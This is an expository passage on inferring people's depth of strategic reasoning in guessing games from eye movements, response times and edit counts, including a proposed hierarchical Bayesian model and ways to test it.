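Golman and colleagues compared their model with level-k, the cognitive hierarchy, quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection, using choices that Stahl and Wilson had collected. Their model most accurately predicted the choices they had left out when fitting it. This shows that accumulation can produce strategic behaviour, but the comparison used only choices, so it isn't evidence that people's attention moves as the model describes.

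### Does the kind of game explain the disagreement?

The games that Stewart and colleagues used gave even players capable of higher-level reasoning little reason to look at the opponent's payoffs. Every game was symmetric, so the opponent's four payoffs were the same numbers as the player's own, in different places. A player who noticed this could work out the opponent's payoffs without looking at them. In addition, levels 1 and 2 predicted opposite choices in only eight of the 64 games. In the rest, they agreed or predicted a guess, so thinking about the opponent usually made no difference to the player's choice.

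By contrast, each further step in Chen and colleagues' game leads to a new place on the map, and in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games a level-2 player must open boxes that a level-1 player can leave closed. Those players also had to pass a test of their understanding, and they spent minutes rather than seconds on each game. If people reason in steps only when the game requires it, we should expect to find step-by-step reasoning in these experiments but not in the Warwick one.

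But the studies also compared different models. Chen and colleagues, like Costa-Gomes and Crawford, compared levels mainly with each other and with equilibrium, so their results can't show that levels describe gaze better than accumulation does. Stewart and colleagues compared levels with accumulation directly. An accumulation model might fit the lookups in the other games too, although it would need to represent the opponent's reasoning, as Golman and colleagues' model does.

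Small payoff tables can't be the whole explanation either, because Polonio and his co-authors also used them and found a group whose gaze fitted level 2. They grouped people by their gaze patterns, whereas Stewart and colleagues mostly described the average player. Averaging people who look at their own payoffs, people who compare payoffs within cells and people who look everywhere could hide a minority who reason in steps. Knoepfle, Wang and Camerer (2009) used larger tables that people played repeatedly, and found that models of learning from experience fitted people's choices best, while models like level-k fitted their eye movements best.

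To test whether players reason about the opponent, an experimenter could swap the opponent's payoffs between Left and Right in the small table and leave the player's own payoffs unchanged. A level-2 player would then expect Left, finish by comparing her own 8 and 4, and pick Top. Someone who only accumulates differences between her own payoffs should look at them and choose as she did before the swap. The test would be less useful for separating level 2 from the dual accumulator model, in which attention also moves to the column the opponent prefers, but more gradually.

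### Counting shifts of gaze

Some researchers treat each shift of attention as a step of reasoning. *Estimating Hidden Markov Models (HMMs) of the cognitive process in strategic thinking* (2023) applies this idea to hide-and-seek. One player picks a spot in a photograph to hide in, and the other tries to pick the same spot. Each has six seconds to choose. An algorithm trained on other people's gaze rated how eye-catching each spot was.

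A hidden Markov model assumes that a person is always in one of several unobserved states and that her next state depends only on her current one. Here, the best model had two states, one for looking at eye-catching places and one for looking at less obvious ones. Nearly everyone started with something eye-catching, including 87% of hiders. At each fixation, hiders then had a 32% chance of moving from eye-catching to less obvious places and only a 7% chance of moving back. For seekers, the chances were 21% and 12%. Where people looked therefore depended on their role, and in a sensible way.

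The study then counts each switch between the two kinds of place as one level of reasoning. Players averaged about 1.3 levels and rarely reached three, much as in other experiments. A player's level as a hider correlated with her level as a seeker (0.55), but not with her level when both players were trying to pick the same spot.

However, a hider whose eyes moved at random with the estimated probabilities would make three or more switches only about 7% of the time, because she would usually choose before then. The low levels may therefore reflect how briefly people look more than how deeply they think.

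*Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) compares two guessing games in which further steps of reasoning should move players' eyes in different directions. Each of four players picks a whole number from 0 to 10, and the player closest to her target wins. In one game, the target is 2 plus two thirds of the others' average, so a player wants to go higher when the others do. In the other, it is 10 minus two thirds of their average, so she wants to go lower when they go higher. The equilibrium is 6 in both games.

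Starting from an average of 5, the chain of best responses in the first game is about 5.3, 5.6 and 5.7, always below 6. In the second, it is about 6.7, 5.6 and 6.3, crossing 6 at every step. Funaki and colleagues divided the payoff table into four regions at the number 6 and expected players' eyes to cross between regions more often in the second game. Among 86 students in Tokyo, the average number of crossings was 15.1 in the second game and 8.5 in the first. The total number of fixations and the time spent looking barely differed between the games.

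Another possible explanation is the display, in which the researchers had shaded the best response to each possible average to spare players the arithmetic. In the first game, the shaded cells were mostly where both numbers were low or both were high. In the second, they were mostly where one number was low and the other high. The extra visits in the second game went almost entirely to the regions that had gained shaded cells. Players may have been following the shading, and Funaki and colleagues acknowledge that the layout could have affected the eye movements. None of the gaze measures significantly predicted how far a player's choice was from equilibrium.

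The study's most useful result for judging lookups is that students who were better at strategic reasoning looked more. Before the main games, the students played six rounds against computer opponents whose strategies they knew, so each round had a right answer and the rounds gave a separate measure of skill. In the first of the two games, the most skilled third made 79 fixations on average, the middle third 47 and the least skilled third 34. In the experiment with provisional choices, by contrast, constant clicking was mostly a sign of confusion.

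More skilled students also looked more at the labels for their own options and for their opponents'. Attention to their own options seemed to rise at a lower level of skill, as if people learn to consider their own choices before their opponents'. But the evidence for this order was weak (p = 0.06 in one game and 0.16 in the other).

### Pupil size

Most eye-trackers also record the size of the pupil, which widens when people make a mental effort. Brocas and colleagues credit Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) with being the first to combine pupil size with lookups, in a game where one player can mislead another about the facts. Pupil size could help distinguish a player who is working something out from one who is staring blankly at the same payoff, which neither response time nor gaze can do. It can't show what she is working out or how many steps she has taken, because a hard multiplication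 and a hard thought about the opponent could widen the pupil equally. Pupils also widen with excitement and in dimmer light, and they react with a delay, so a change may be a response to an earlier lookup. To use pupil size as evidence of reasoning, an experimenter would need to keep screen brightness constant and compare each player's pupil size in the game with her pupil size in a task that requires similar arithmetic but has no opponent.

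## A hierarchical model of choices, times and edits

Every measure in the earlier experiments has more than one possible explanation. A slow guess of 22 could come from a player who took two steps of reasoning, from a slow reader, or from someone who got lost and picked a number. We can weigh these explanations by comparing how probable the player's choice, time and edits together are under each one. The joint model below does this for many players and decisions at once. It combines published parts and is not an established model that experimenters have tested on games.

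The main part of the model comes from educational testing. *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2007) models computerised tests using an ability and a speed for each person, and a difficulty and a time intensity for each question. Ability and difficulty determine the chance of a correct answer, while speed and time intensity determine how long the answer takes. The model is hierarchical because each person's ability and speed come from a population distribution, which the researcher estimates at the same time. An earlier report with the same title (van der Linden, 2005) gives the full equations and explains how to replace one component without rebuilding the rest.

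In a game, the player's hidden level replaces her ability in the model, because a guess such as 22 isn't right or wrong. The model also needs a way to identify choices made without any steps of reasoning, an effect of steps on response time, and a component for edits.

### Hidden levels and hidden guesses

Each person p has a hidden level k_p of 1, 2 or 3, which is the number of steps she takes when she reasons in steps. Each of her decisions d has a hidden indicator z_pd, which is 1 if she carried out the steps and 0 if she guessed or picked a salient number. Her depth of reasoning on that decision is

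depth = z_pd × k_p.

A level-2 player who picks 22 because it is her birthday therefore has a depth of zero on that decision. The indicator equals 1 with probability ω_p, the share of player p's decisions on which she reasons in steps.

The hidden level applies only within a family of similar games, since Georganas and his co-authors found that people's levels barely carried over from one family to another. A researcher who combines families should give each person a separate level for each family.

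Researchers who study testing already use hidden indicators to separate attempts at a problem from guesses. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) lists several extensions of van der Linden's model that do this. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) is a closer precedent for games. In its model of choices and response times, people switch between an "engaged" state, in which they respond to the task, and a "lapsed" state, in which they guess.

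Bian and colleagues applied the model to a 200-trial task in which people judged whether a cartoon face's mouth was short or long. Correct answers for one of the two mouths earned rewards more often. People with major depression were engaged less of the time than healthy people, but took longer to decide when they were engaged. A single measure of effort would have missed this pattern, because slowness would have had to count as a sign of either engagement or disengagement.

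They also point out that choices alone often contain too little information to estimate a model with several hidden strategies, which is a reason to include response times. In their model, a person who lapses on one trial may be more likely to lapse on the next. The same could be true of a tired player in a long series of games. If so, z_pd should depend on the indicator for her previous decision.

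### The choice

Let b_g(k) be the level-k choice in game g, such as 33 for level 1 and 22 for level 2 in the guessing game. The probability that the player chooses x is

- proportional to exp(−(x − b_g(k))² / 2w²) if she carried out the steps, and
- λ_g q_g(x) + (1 − λ_g)/N_g if she didn't.

w measures how far arithmetic mistakes spread choices around the exact answer. N_g is the number of options. A share λ_g of the guesses goes to salient options, such as 50 in the guessing game or 20 in the 11–20 game, and q_g describes how often each is chosen. Someone who has heard of the equilibrium and chooses 0 without working it out also counts as not having carried out the steps.

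Measuring errors by their distance from the exact answer makes sense in the guessing game, where a player who reasons two steps may multiply badly and choose 23. It makes less sense in the 11–20 game, where 17 and 18 correspond to different levels of reasoning. For that game, the researcher could instead use the rule from noisy introspection, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its expected payoff.

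### The response time

The model explains the logarithm of the response time t_pd:

ln t_pd = a_g − s_p + γ_g(1 − z_pd) + δ_pg z_pd k_p + ε_pd.

The game effect a_g is high for games that take a long time to read and understand. Personal speed s_p is high for people who do everything quickly. The term γ_g is how much longer or shorter a guess takes, and δ_pg is the effect of each step. The term ε_pd is random variation that follows a bell curve. People also speed up with practice, so a researcher should add a term for that.

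The model uses the logarithm of response time because response times can't be negative and a few are very long. Effects that add on the log scale multiply the response time itself, so if δ_pg is 0.2, each step makes the decision about 22% longer.

The game effects matter most when different people face different games. Van der Linden describes a computerised test in which ability and speed were unrelated, yet more able students took longer because the program gave them harder questions, which tended to take more time. Something similar can happen in repeated games, where players who do well may face different situations from players who do badly.

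The effect of a step can differ between people and between games:

δ_pg = δ + δ_p + δ_g.

Here δ is the average effect, and δ_p and δ_g are the deviations for each person and game. All three can be positive or negative. A person who reasons further may also see the pattern sooner, which would make the effect negative. In Gonçalves's model, a more able player can be faster or slower depending on how hard the problem is. If the researcher required δ to be positive, she would be assuming that slow players reason more deeply, and she could no longer use the response times to test that assumption.

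This direct effect departs from van der Linden's model. *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy* explains that in his model, response time doesn't depend on ability once we know a person's speed. Van der Linden objected to an earlier model by Thissen that put ability into the equation for time. He argued that although able people may tend to be faster, this tendency describes a population, while the equation describes one person whose ability and speed are fixed.

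The objection applies here too. If level-2 players tend to be slow people, the model's estimate of the time a second step takes could reflect their general slowness instead. The researcher should therefore let average personal speed differ between levels, and she needs a measure of speed from outside the game.

### When two ways of choosing conflict

Response times may also depend on whether a player's first idea agrees with her reasoning. Spiliopoulos (2018) studied this with a Bayesian hierarchical model in *The determinants of response time in a repeated constant-sum game*. The same two players met repeatedly, one player's gain was the other's loss, and in equilibrium both randomised.

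The model has two decision rules. A player following the simple rule repeats a choice that has just won and changes one that has just lost, while a player following the more complex rule looks for patterns in the opponent's play. People took longer when the two rules called for different actions. They were fastest after a win with the largest possible payoff and significantly slower after a loss.

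In Spiliopoulos's model, both rules can influence the time of a single decision. In the joint model, a choice comes either from steps of reasoning or from a guess, so the two don't compete. To allow for conflict, a researcher could add a term to the time equation for cases where the level-k choice differs from the salient one. If a player is torn between the safe 20 and a request of 17, the model could then attribute part of her extra time to that conflict instead of attributing all of it to three steps of reasoning. In a repeated game, another term could account for the result of the previous round.

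Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2018) argue that researchers need models of the decision process, not just of its outcome, to make full use of response times. The joint model only partly meets this standard, because it includes steps of reasoning but its equation for time describes how long decisions take without explaining why. Bian and colleagues instead used an evidence-accumulation model for response times, which explains both the choice and its timing, but only for decisions with two options.

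### What a 40-second response tells us

In the Cologne guessing game, a single response time is weak evidence of whether a player reasoned at level 1 or level 2. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's regression implies average response times of 22.9 seconds for level 1 and 27.9 seconds for level 2, with a standard deviation of about 14.6 seconds within each level.

If times follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio in favour of level 2 over level 1 for a response of t seconds is

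exp[(5.0 / 14.6²) × (t − 25.4)],

where 25.4 is the midpoint between the two averages. For a 40-second response, this is about 1.4. If we thought beforehand that the player was equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, the chance that she is level 2 rises from 50% to 58%. A 60-second response would give a ratio of about 2.3, and a 20-second response would favour level 1 by about 1.1 to 1.

A bell curve is only an approximation, because it would make about 6% of level-1 times negative. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a similar spread, as in the joint model, the ratio for 40 seconds is about 1.5. The regression also counts some random guesses as level 1 or level 2, so the ratio for players who actually carried out the steps could be higher or lower.

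### The number of edits

Edit counts vary far more than the usual model for counts allows. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so an average of 51 edits implies a standard deviation of about 7. Among the naive players in Agranov and colleagues' experiment, it was 56. The negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter, r, that allows for this. The probability of e edits is

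[Γ(e + r) / (Γ(r) e!)] × (r / (r + m))^r × (m / (r + m))^e,

where m is the expected number of edits and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The variance is m + m²/r, so a small r means that people differ widely. The expected number for person p on decision d is given by

ln m_pd = c_g + h_p + κ_g(1 − z_pd).

The game effect c_g accounts for the screen layout and the time available. The term h_p is the person's editing habit, and κ_g is how many more or fewer edits she makes when she isn't reasoning in steps. Another term could allow for extra edits with each step.

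We can fit one such distribution to the 28 naive players, who averaged 51.2 edits, and another to the 32 sophisticated players, who averaged 9.3. Matching the published averages and standard deviations gives an r of 0.85 for the naive players and 0.26 for the sophisticated players. The table shows the resulting likelihood ratios.

| Number of edits | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 to 1 for a sophisticated player |
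| 10 | about even |
| 30 | 2.5 to 1 for a naive player |
| 50 | 4.2 to 1 for a naive player |
| 100 | 11 to 1 for a naive player |

A player who made thirty edits would have about a 69% chance of being naive, compared with 47% for all players in the experiment. The 69% estimate is probably too high, because frequent clicking itself made a player more likely to be classified as naive.

The ratio for zero edits depends heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution, which implies that 39% of the sophisticated players never changed their number. That figure is possible, since 14 of the 32 kept the same number throughout the last 90 seconds, but checking it would require the individual records.

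Each student in that experiment also played only once, so we can't separate her editing habit from her confusion.

### Combining the three measures

For a level-k player, the joint probability of a choice x, a time t and e edits is

ω_p × P(x | steps) × f(t | steps) × P(e | steps) + (1 − ω_p) × P(x | guess) × f(t | guess) × P(e | guess),

where f is the probability density of the time. The researcher never finds out which of the two cases occurred. She adds them together, and the size of each part shows how much it contributes to explaining the record.

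Multiplying the three probabilities assumes conditional independence. Van der Linden defends this assumption by arguing that if ability and speed capture everything about a person that affects answers and times, nothing else connects the two. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption to combine choices, response times and gaze. They asked 30 people to choose between mobile phone contracts, and adopted the assumption partly because it lets researchers model each measure separately and requires less data. A researcher could add lookups to the joint model in the same way. In *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy*, Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues (2017) describe several ways the assumption can fail, such as when a person's concentration changes.

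Suppose a player guesses 22 after 40 seconds and two edits. In the illustrative population from the start, 45% of people choose at random, 20% are true level-1 players and 6% are true level-2 players. To calculate how likely she is to be level 2, suppose also that

- reasoners' choices spread around the exact answer with a standard deviation of 3,
- half of all level-1 players answer within 20 seconds, and half of all level-2 players within 24,
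- times vary as much as in the Cologne experiment, and
- random players edit like the naive students in Agranov and colleagues' experiment, and reasoners like the sophisticated ones.

The result depends on how long random players take to answer. The table compares a population in which half of the random players answer within 12 seconds with one in which half take at least 30 seconds.

| Evidence used | Chance of level 2 if random players are quick | Chance of level 2 if random players are slow |
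|---|---|---|
| Choice | 64% | 64% |
| Choice and time | 93% | 57% |
| Choice, time and edits | 97% | 78% |

The same 40-second response time is strong evidence of reasoning in one population and weak evidence against it in the other, so the equation for time includes γ_g and lets it take either sign. The researcher has to estimate from the data whether guessers in her game give up quickly or take a long time to answer.

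These figures combine numbers from different experiments, so they illustrate the method and don't describe a real player. The edit data come from students who had three minutes and earned money for their provisional choices.

### Population distributions and partial pooling

Most experiments record only a few decisions per person, which isn't enough to estimate her speed, editing habit, share of reasoned decisions and step effect separately. The joint model therefore treats them as draws from a population. The share of people at level k is π_k, and the other characteristics follow a joint bell curve:

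(s_p, h_p, logit ω_p, δ_p) ~ Normal(mean, covariance matrix).

The logit, ln(ω_p / (1 − ω_p)), converts a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The covariance matrix shows how the characteristics vary and whether they are correlated, for example whether fast players also edit more. If they do, a player's edits help us estimate her speed. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes the same advantage in van der Linden's model, where data on speed improve the estimate of ability if speed and ability are related.

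A hierarchical model estimates each person's behavior with a weighted average of their own data and the population average, which statisticians call partial pooling. The weight on a person's own data rises with the number of decisions they make and falls with the amount of noise in each. This makes a researcher less likely to label someone slow after a single long decision than if every person were estimated separately, while still allowing for real differences that a single average for everybody would ignore.

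For personal speed, the weight after n decisions is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation in single response times that comes from people's habitual pace. We can estimate ρ roughly from the Cologne experiment. Students' average times over four ordinary 11–20 games had a correlation of 0.48 with their average times over four flat ones. Averages of four decisions are less noisy than single decisions, so the correlation between single decisions is lower, at about 0.19.

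Suppose a player takes 50% longer than is typical for the game. After one decision, the weight on her own data is 0.19, so we should expect her to be only about 8% slower than others in future. If she keeps the same pace for four decisions, the estimate rises to 21%, and after twenty decisions it reaches 40%.

Partial pooling is especially useful for estimating the step effect. If a person makes only three decisions, one distraction could make her seem to get faster with every step. The model keeps her estimate close to the population average until there is more data from her.

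The drawback is that the model also pulls its estimates for genuinely unusual people towards the average. A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the population. Gill and Prowse, for example, found two types of student, only one of which adjusted to the situation. If step effects also come in two types, a single bell curve would be centred on a value that describes few people well, and a mixture of two populations would be better.

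A computer can estimate the whole model by simulation, repeatedly drawing plausible values for one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. Van der Linden used a method of this kind. The result for each decision is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the player took two steps, rather than a fixed label.

### Correcting for personal speed

Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, describe a simple way to correct for personal speed. They write a response time as

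t = c × η × ε,

where c is the time that the decision itself would take, η is larger for people who are generally slow, and ε is noise. Each person also answers a baseline question, such as one about marital status, which takes her

t_b = φ × η,

where φ varies for reasons unrelated to her general speed. Dividing one by the other gives t / t_b = c × ε / φ, which no longer contains η.

For example, suppose Anne and Bob each take 40 seconds to choose a number. Anne needed 8 seconds for the baseline question and Bob needed 4, so Anne's corrected time is 40/8 = 5 and Bob's is 40/4 = 10. Relative to their baseline times, Bob spent twice as long on the game as Anne.

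Dividing by a person's time on the baseline question removes variation from habitual pace but adds noise, because baseline times vary too. In the Cologne data, if 19% of the variation comes from habitual pace and the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of about 0.54, habitual pace has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Dividing reduces the total noise only if the baseline's own noise has a standard deviation below 0.23. If it were 0.46, dividing would increase the total standard deviation from 0.54 to about 0.67.

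The joint model avoids this problem by treating the baseline question as one more decision, with no steps of reasoning:

ln t_b = a_b − s_p + noise.

Partial pooling then determines how much the model corrects for a person's baseline time. With the noisy baseline, it would correct for only about a fifth of the difference between that time and the average, and the total noise would fall slightly, to 0.53. A researcher can do better by asking several baseline questions. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier timed four and included the result as a control in their regressions instead of dividing by it.

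Benkert and colleagues mainly use response times to measure how strongly people prefer one option, assuming that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. They tested this on an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. When the default was no appointment, 34.2% declined, compared with 30.3% when the default was an existing appointment. They used the choices and corrected response times from these two groups to predict that 33.8% would decline if there were no default. In a third group, which had no default, 33.5% declined, which is closer to the prediction than to the 32.3% average of the first two groups.

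In repeated resamples of the first two groups, the prediction based on response times was the closest of three methods 57% of the time. So corrected times can contain useful information that choices alone don't, but this test concerned strength of preference, not steps of reasoning.

In the vaccination experiment, Benkert and colleagues used the time people spent on the rest of the study as the baseline. That would be risky in a study of reasoning, because someone who thinks hard in one game probably thinks hard in the others. Dividing by her total time would remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

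A baseline question about marital status has the opposite weakness. Benkert and colleagues warn that a baseline can't correct for differences in how confusing people find the main question if they all answer the baseline equally fast. A player who is confused by the guessing game may still give her marital status as quickly as anyone else. A better baseline would use the same screen and similar arithmetic but no opponent, for example by asking players to find two thirds of 48 and click on the answer. The model would still need the hidden indicator to allow for players who can do the arithmetic but don't know how to apply it in the game.

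### What identifies each parameter

Data identify a parameter if different values of it would lead to different patterns in the data. Without a convention, the data don't identify some parameters in the joint model. For example, if we add 0.1 to every game effect and to every person's speed, all the predicted times stay the same. Van der Linden solves this by setting average speed to zero, so a person's speed is her difference from the average. The same convention works for editing habits.

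Other parameters depend on the design of the experiment.

| What the researcher wants to estimate | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Shares of people at each level | Choices that cluster at the numbers the levels predict |
| Share of guesses | Choices that no level predicts, such as 71 in the guessing game |
| Game effects and personal speed | Several games, each played by many of the same people |
| Average effect of a step | Baseline times, and tasks that require a known number of steps |
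| Differences in the step effect between people | Several decisions by each person at different depths |
| Editing habits | A practice task with nothing to work out |

The average effect of a step is the hardest to estimate. Within one family of games, a person's level is fixed, so her depth is always either zero or k_p. If she is slow whenever she reasons, we can't tell whether each step takes her a long time or whether starting to reason does. Comparing her with people at other levels helps, but they may also differ from her in speed.

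A solution is to have the player face computer opponents whose rules she knows. She needs one step of reasoning to find the best response to a computer that picks at random, and two if the computer best-responds to random play. Giving her both tasks lets the researcher estimate how much time the second step adds. The researcher can then use that estimate in games against people, although a step may take longer when the player also has to decide what her opponent is like.

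The model needs the choices to identify the hidden indicator. Because γ_g and δ_pg can each be positive or negative, response times alone can't show whether the fast or the slow decisions involved reasoning. If the choices in a game contain little information about levels, the model may only separate fast decisions from slow ones, and the researcher could easily mistake the two groups for guessers and reasoners.

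### Why ten decisions are not ten pieces of evidence

Suppose a player makes ten decisions like the one in the guessing game, without learning any results, and takes 40 seconds over each. Each decision favours level 2 over level 1 by about 1.4 to 1. If the ten response times were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 30 to 1.

But all ten come from the same person. If she is slow by habit, she will be slow every time, and the tenth long response tells us little that we didn't know after the ninth. When decisions share a correlation of ρ, n of them are worth only

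n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.19, ten decisions are worth about 3.7, and the combined ratio is only about 3.6 to 1. As the number of decisions grows, this value approaches 1/ρ, or about 5.3. Even a thousand 40-second decisions would therefore favour level 2 by only about 6 to 1, because they could never show whether she was thinking further or was just a slow person.

A baseline can remove this limit. With a perfect measure of her habitual pace, her ten long decisions would favour level 2 by about 67 to 1 if her pace were average, and by about 11 to 1 if she usually took 6.3 seconds longer than average, which is one standard deviation in habitual pace. To classify one person, a researcher would therefore gain more from a good baseline than from hundreds of extra decisions.

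Even these ratios are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that a second step adds five seconds for everyone. In the joint model, the added time varies between people. If this player's steps are unusually quick or slow, all ten of her times will bias our inference in the same direction, and we can't detect this from a baseline without any steps.

A player who makes the same choice ten times may also have reasoned only once, since after working out 22 in the first round she can choose it again without thinking. The times might show this, because a 40-second decision followed by nine of five seconds looks different from ten decisions of 40 seconds. To use that information, the model would need a third possibility for each decision, besides reasoning and guessing, in which the player repeats her earlier answer.

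## Testing whether process data improve the inference

The joint model gives every player a probability for each level, even if the player's response times and edits contain no information about levels. A researcher therefore has to test those probabilities before trusting them. Some tests require only the model and its data, while others require separate evidence of how people reasoned, such as their written explanations.

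### Simulated players

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the players' levels and uses the model to generate their choices, response times and edits. She then fits the model to these records and counts how often it recovers the right level. She can also check the model's probabilities. About 70% of the players to whom it gives a 70% chance of being level 2 should be level 2.

Simulation also shows how much we can learn from a given kind of data. If response times vary as much as in the Cologne guessing game, even a perfect model using just one response time per player would tell level 1 from level 2 correctly only 57% of the time. A model can therefore score low even if nothing is wrong with it.

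Small samples are another problem. Suppose a second step really adds five seconds. With only 38 students at level 1 and 12 at level 2, as in Cologne, the level-2 students would still be faster on average in about 15% of repeated experiments. Reducing that to 2.5% would require about 66 players at each level.

A model that recovers levels from its own simulations may still be wrong about how people think, so a researcher should also simulate players who break the model's assumptions, such as players who accumulate evidence about their own payoffs and never reason in steps. If the model labels many of these players level 2 with high confidence, it could mislabel real people in the same way.

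### Predicting unseen choices

Nobody knows real players' true levels, but a researcher can hold back some of their choices and test how well the model predicts them. She fits one version of the model to the remaining choices alone and another to those choices and the process data, then compares how well each predicts the held-back choices. Such tests are rare in research on levels of reasoning, as Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle note in *Who is Strategic?* (2016).

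A good way to compare models is to average the natural logarithm of the probability each one gave to what the player actually chose. This is better than counting correct predictions, because a model can be right more often and still be badly overconfident. Suppose there are two options, and one model always gives its predicted option a 60% chance and is right 60% of the time. It scores −0.67. A second model always gives its predicted option a 95% chance and is right 65% of the time. It scores −1.08, which is worse, because its confident mistakes greatly lower the average.

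Byrne, Reynolds and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting choice behaviour in economic games using gaze data*, predicted the choices of people whose data were not used to train their model. They used gaze recordings of 243 people, each playing ten three-option games against a computer that always played the equilibrium. For each decision, they drew the player's eye movements as a picture that left out the payoff values. Colours showed the order of the movements and how many times the player looked at each payoff.

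They then trained an image-recognition network on data from about 70% of the people, used another 20% to check it during development, and tested it on the remaining 10%. The table compares the network with a simpler image classifier and with logistic regression, the usual statistical method for this kind of data.

| Method | Did she choose the equilibrium? | Which of three strategies did she follow? |
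|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition network | 78% correct | 65% correct |
| Simpler image classifier | 73% correct | 61% correct |
| Logistic regression | 67% correct | 60% correct |

Guessing would be right about half the time on the first question. People often look last at the option they are about to choose, which could make prediction too easy. But the network was still right 68% of the time when it saw only the first five seconds of each decision, which took 16 seconds on average. Its confidence was also more closely related to how much a player looked at the opponent's payoffs (r = 0.76) than to the player's response time (r = 0.31).

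These results don't show how much gaze data add to choice data, because all three methods used gaze. Byrne and colleagues found that people tended to use the same strategy from game to game, so a model given someone's first nine choices might predict the tenth just as well without gaze data. The test group had only about 25 people, so a handful of unusual players could change the figures by several points.

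To test for levels of reasoning, the researcher should predict each choice from process data on the player's earlier decisions. With data from the same decision, the model may predict well only because the data record her eyes or cursor settling on her answer.

### Counting hesitation twice

Conditional independence fails if some people hesitate over everything, because they will be slow and will also keep changing their selection.

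Suppose we want to know whether a player is confused or reasoning, and we start with a 50% chance of each. On a suitable scale, response times and edit counts both follow bell curves, and confused players average half a standard deviation higher than reasoners on each. This player is two standard deviations above the reasoners' average on both. Either measure alone favours confusion by 2.4 to 1. If we multiply the two ratios, we get 5.8 to 1, or an 85% chance that she is confused.

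But if times and edits have a correlation of r among players of the same kind, the correct ratio is

exp[1.75 / (1 + r)].

When r is 0.6, the odds are only 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If r were 1, the edits would add no evidence beyond the response time, and the chance would be 71%.

The joint model partly allows for this by letting habitual speed and editing habits be correlated across people. It doesn't allow for a player who hesitates over one decision, or for the time each edit takes. To check for such links, the researcher can calculate how much longer each decision took than the model predicted, and how many more edits it contained. These two differences should be unrelated among players at the same level. With one decision from each of 128 players, however, a correlation of 0.1 could easily be due to chance, so the test will miss weak links.

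A model can also pass this test for the wrong reason. If hesitant people respond slowly and edit their answers often, the model may fit the data best by treating them as a separate level. The researcher should suspect this if the members of a level resemble each other in their times and edits but don't cluster at the number the level predicts. She could then give each decision a hesitation term that affects both its time and its edits.

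### When one response time outweighs the choice

A model of response times that fits badly can outweigh the evidence from choices. Suppose a player guesses 27. Under the assumptions used earlier for the player who guessed 22, with random players who answer quickly, her guess alone implies a 20% chance that she is level 2. If she took five minutes because she answered her phone, the model raises that chance to 74%.

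This happens because five minutes is extremely improbable at every level if the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. It is slightly less improbable at level 2, where the typical time is longest, so it counts as evidence for level 2. If we instead allow a 2% chance, the same at every level, of an interruption of any length, the five minutes are almost no evidence of the player's level, and the estimate falls back to about 20%.

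The researcher can find cases like this by fitting the model with and without response times and looking at the players whose levels change most. If a few extreme times cause most of the changes, the time equation needs to be revised. She can also shuffle the times among players in the same game and fit the model again. If the shuffled times improve its predictions as much as the real ones did, the real times gave the model no information about individual players.

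### Asking players to repeat their own guesses

Fragiadakis and colleagues found a way to check whether people followed a rule without knowing the rule. Stanford undergraduates played 20 two-person guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. The researchers classified a student if at least eight of her guesses exactly matched the predictions of a single rule (a level, the equilibrium or a related rule). Thirty percent of students met this standard.

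About 45 minutes after playing each game, the students saw it again with an unexpected new task. One group earned money for repeating their earlier guesses. Another group switched roles and played against a computer that made their own earlier guesses, so they had to best-respond to themselves. Neither group could see the earlier guesses.

| Result | Classified students | Unclassified students |
|---|---|---|
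| Repeated at least eight guesses exactly | 72% | 40% |
| Best-responded exactly to at least eight guesses | 81% | 20% |

Good memories don't explain this. In a separate group, 20 students first responded to random numbers and then tried to repeat their responses. On average they repeated 3.9 of their 20 responses, and none repeated as many as eight. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle either, since students who could see the number they were responding to almost always found the best response.

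A label based on many exact guesses identifies people who follow a rule, and most of them can also reason about an opponent who uses it. But 18 of the 31 students who successfully repeated their guesses had no label. One of them apparently worked out the level-1 guess for herself and for her opponent, then took the average. A model that includes only levels and random guessing would have to classify her as a random guesser or assign her a level that doesn't fit.

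The classification used only guesses, so the experiment doesn't test whether process data improve the inference, but its second task would make a good test. If response times and edits help, a model that uses them should be better than a choice-only model at predicting which unclassified students can repeat their guesses. The task would be a weaker test of depth, because best-responding to your own earlier guess takes one more step no matter how many steps the guess took.

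### Arguments written for a teammate

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, gave people a reason to explain their thinking before they knew anyone else's. They put players of the guessing game into teams of two. Each player sent her teammate a suggested number and a message arguing for it. After reading the messages, both made a final choice. The computer randomly picked one of these choices to count for the team, so a player who wanted her number to count had to make a convincing case for it.

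Coders first read only the messages and recorded the lowest level consistent with each one. They then also looked at the suggested numbers and recorded the highest consistent level. Only the first rating is independent of the choice, so it is better for comparison with a model's inferred levels.

Burchardi and Penczynski estimated that about a third of the players weren't thinking strategically. Almost 60% of the higher-level players started their reasoning from an average of exactly 50, as the standard level-k model assumes.

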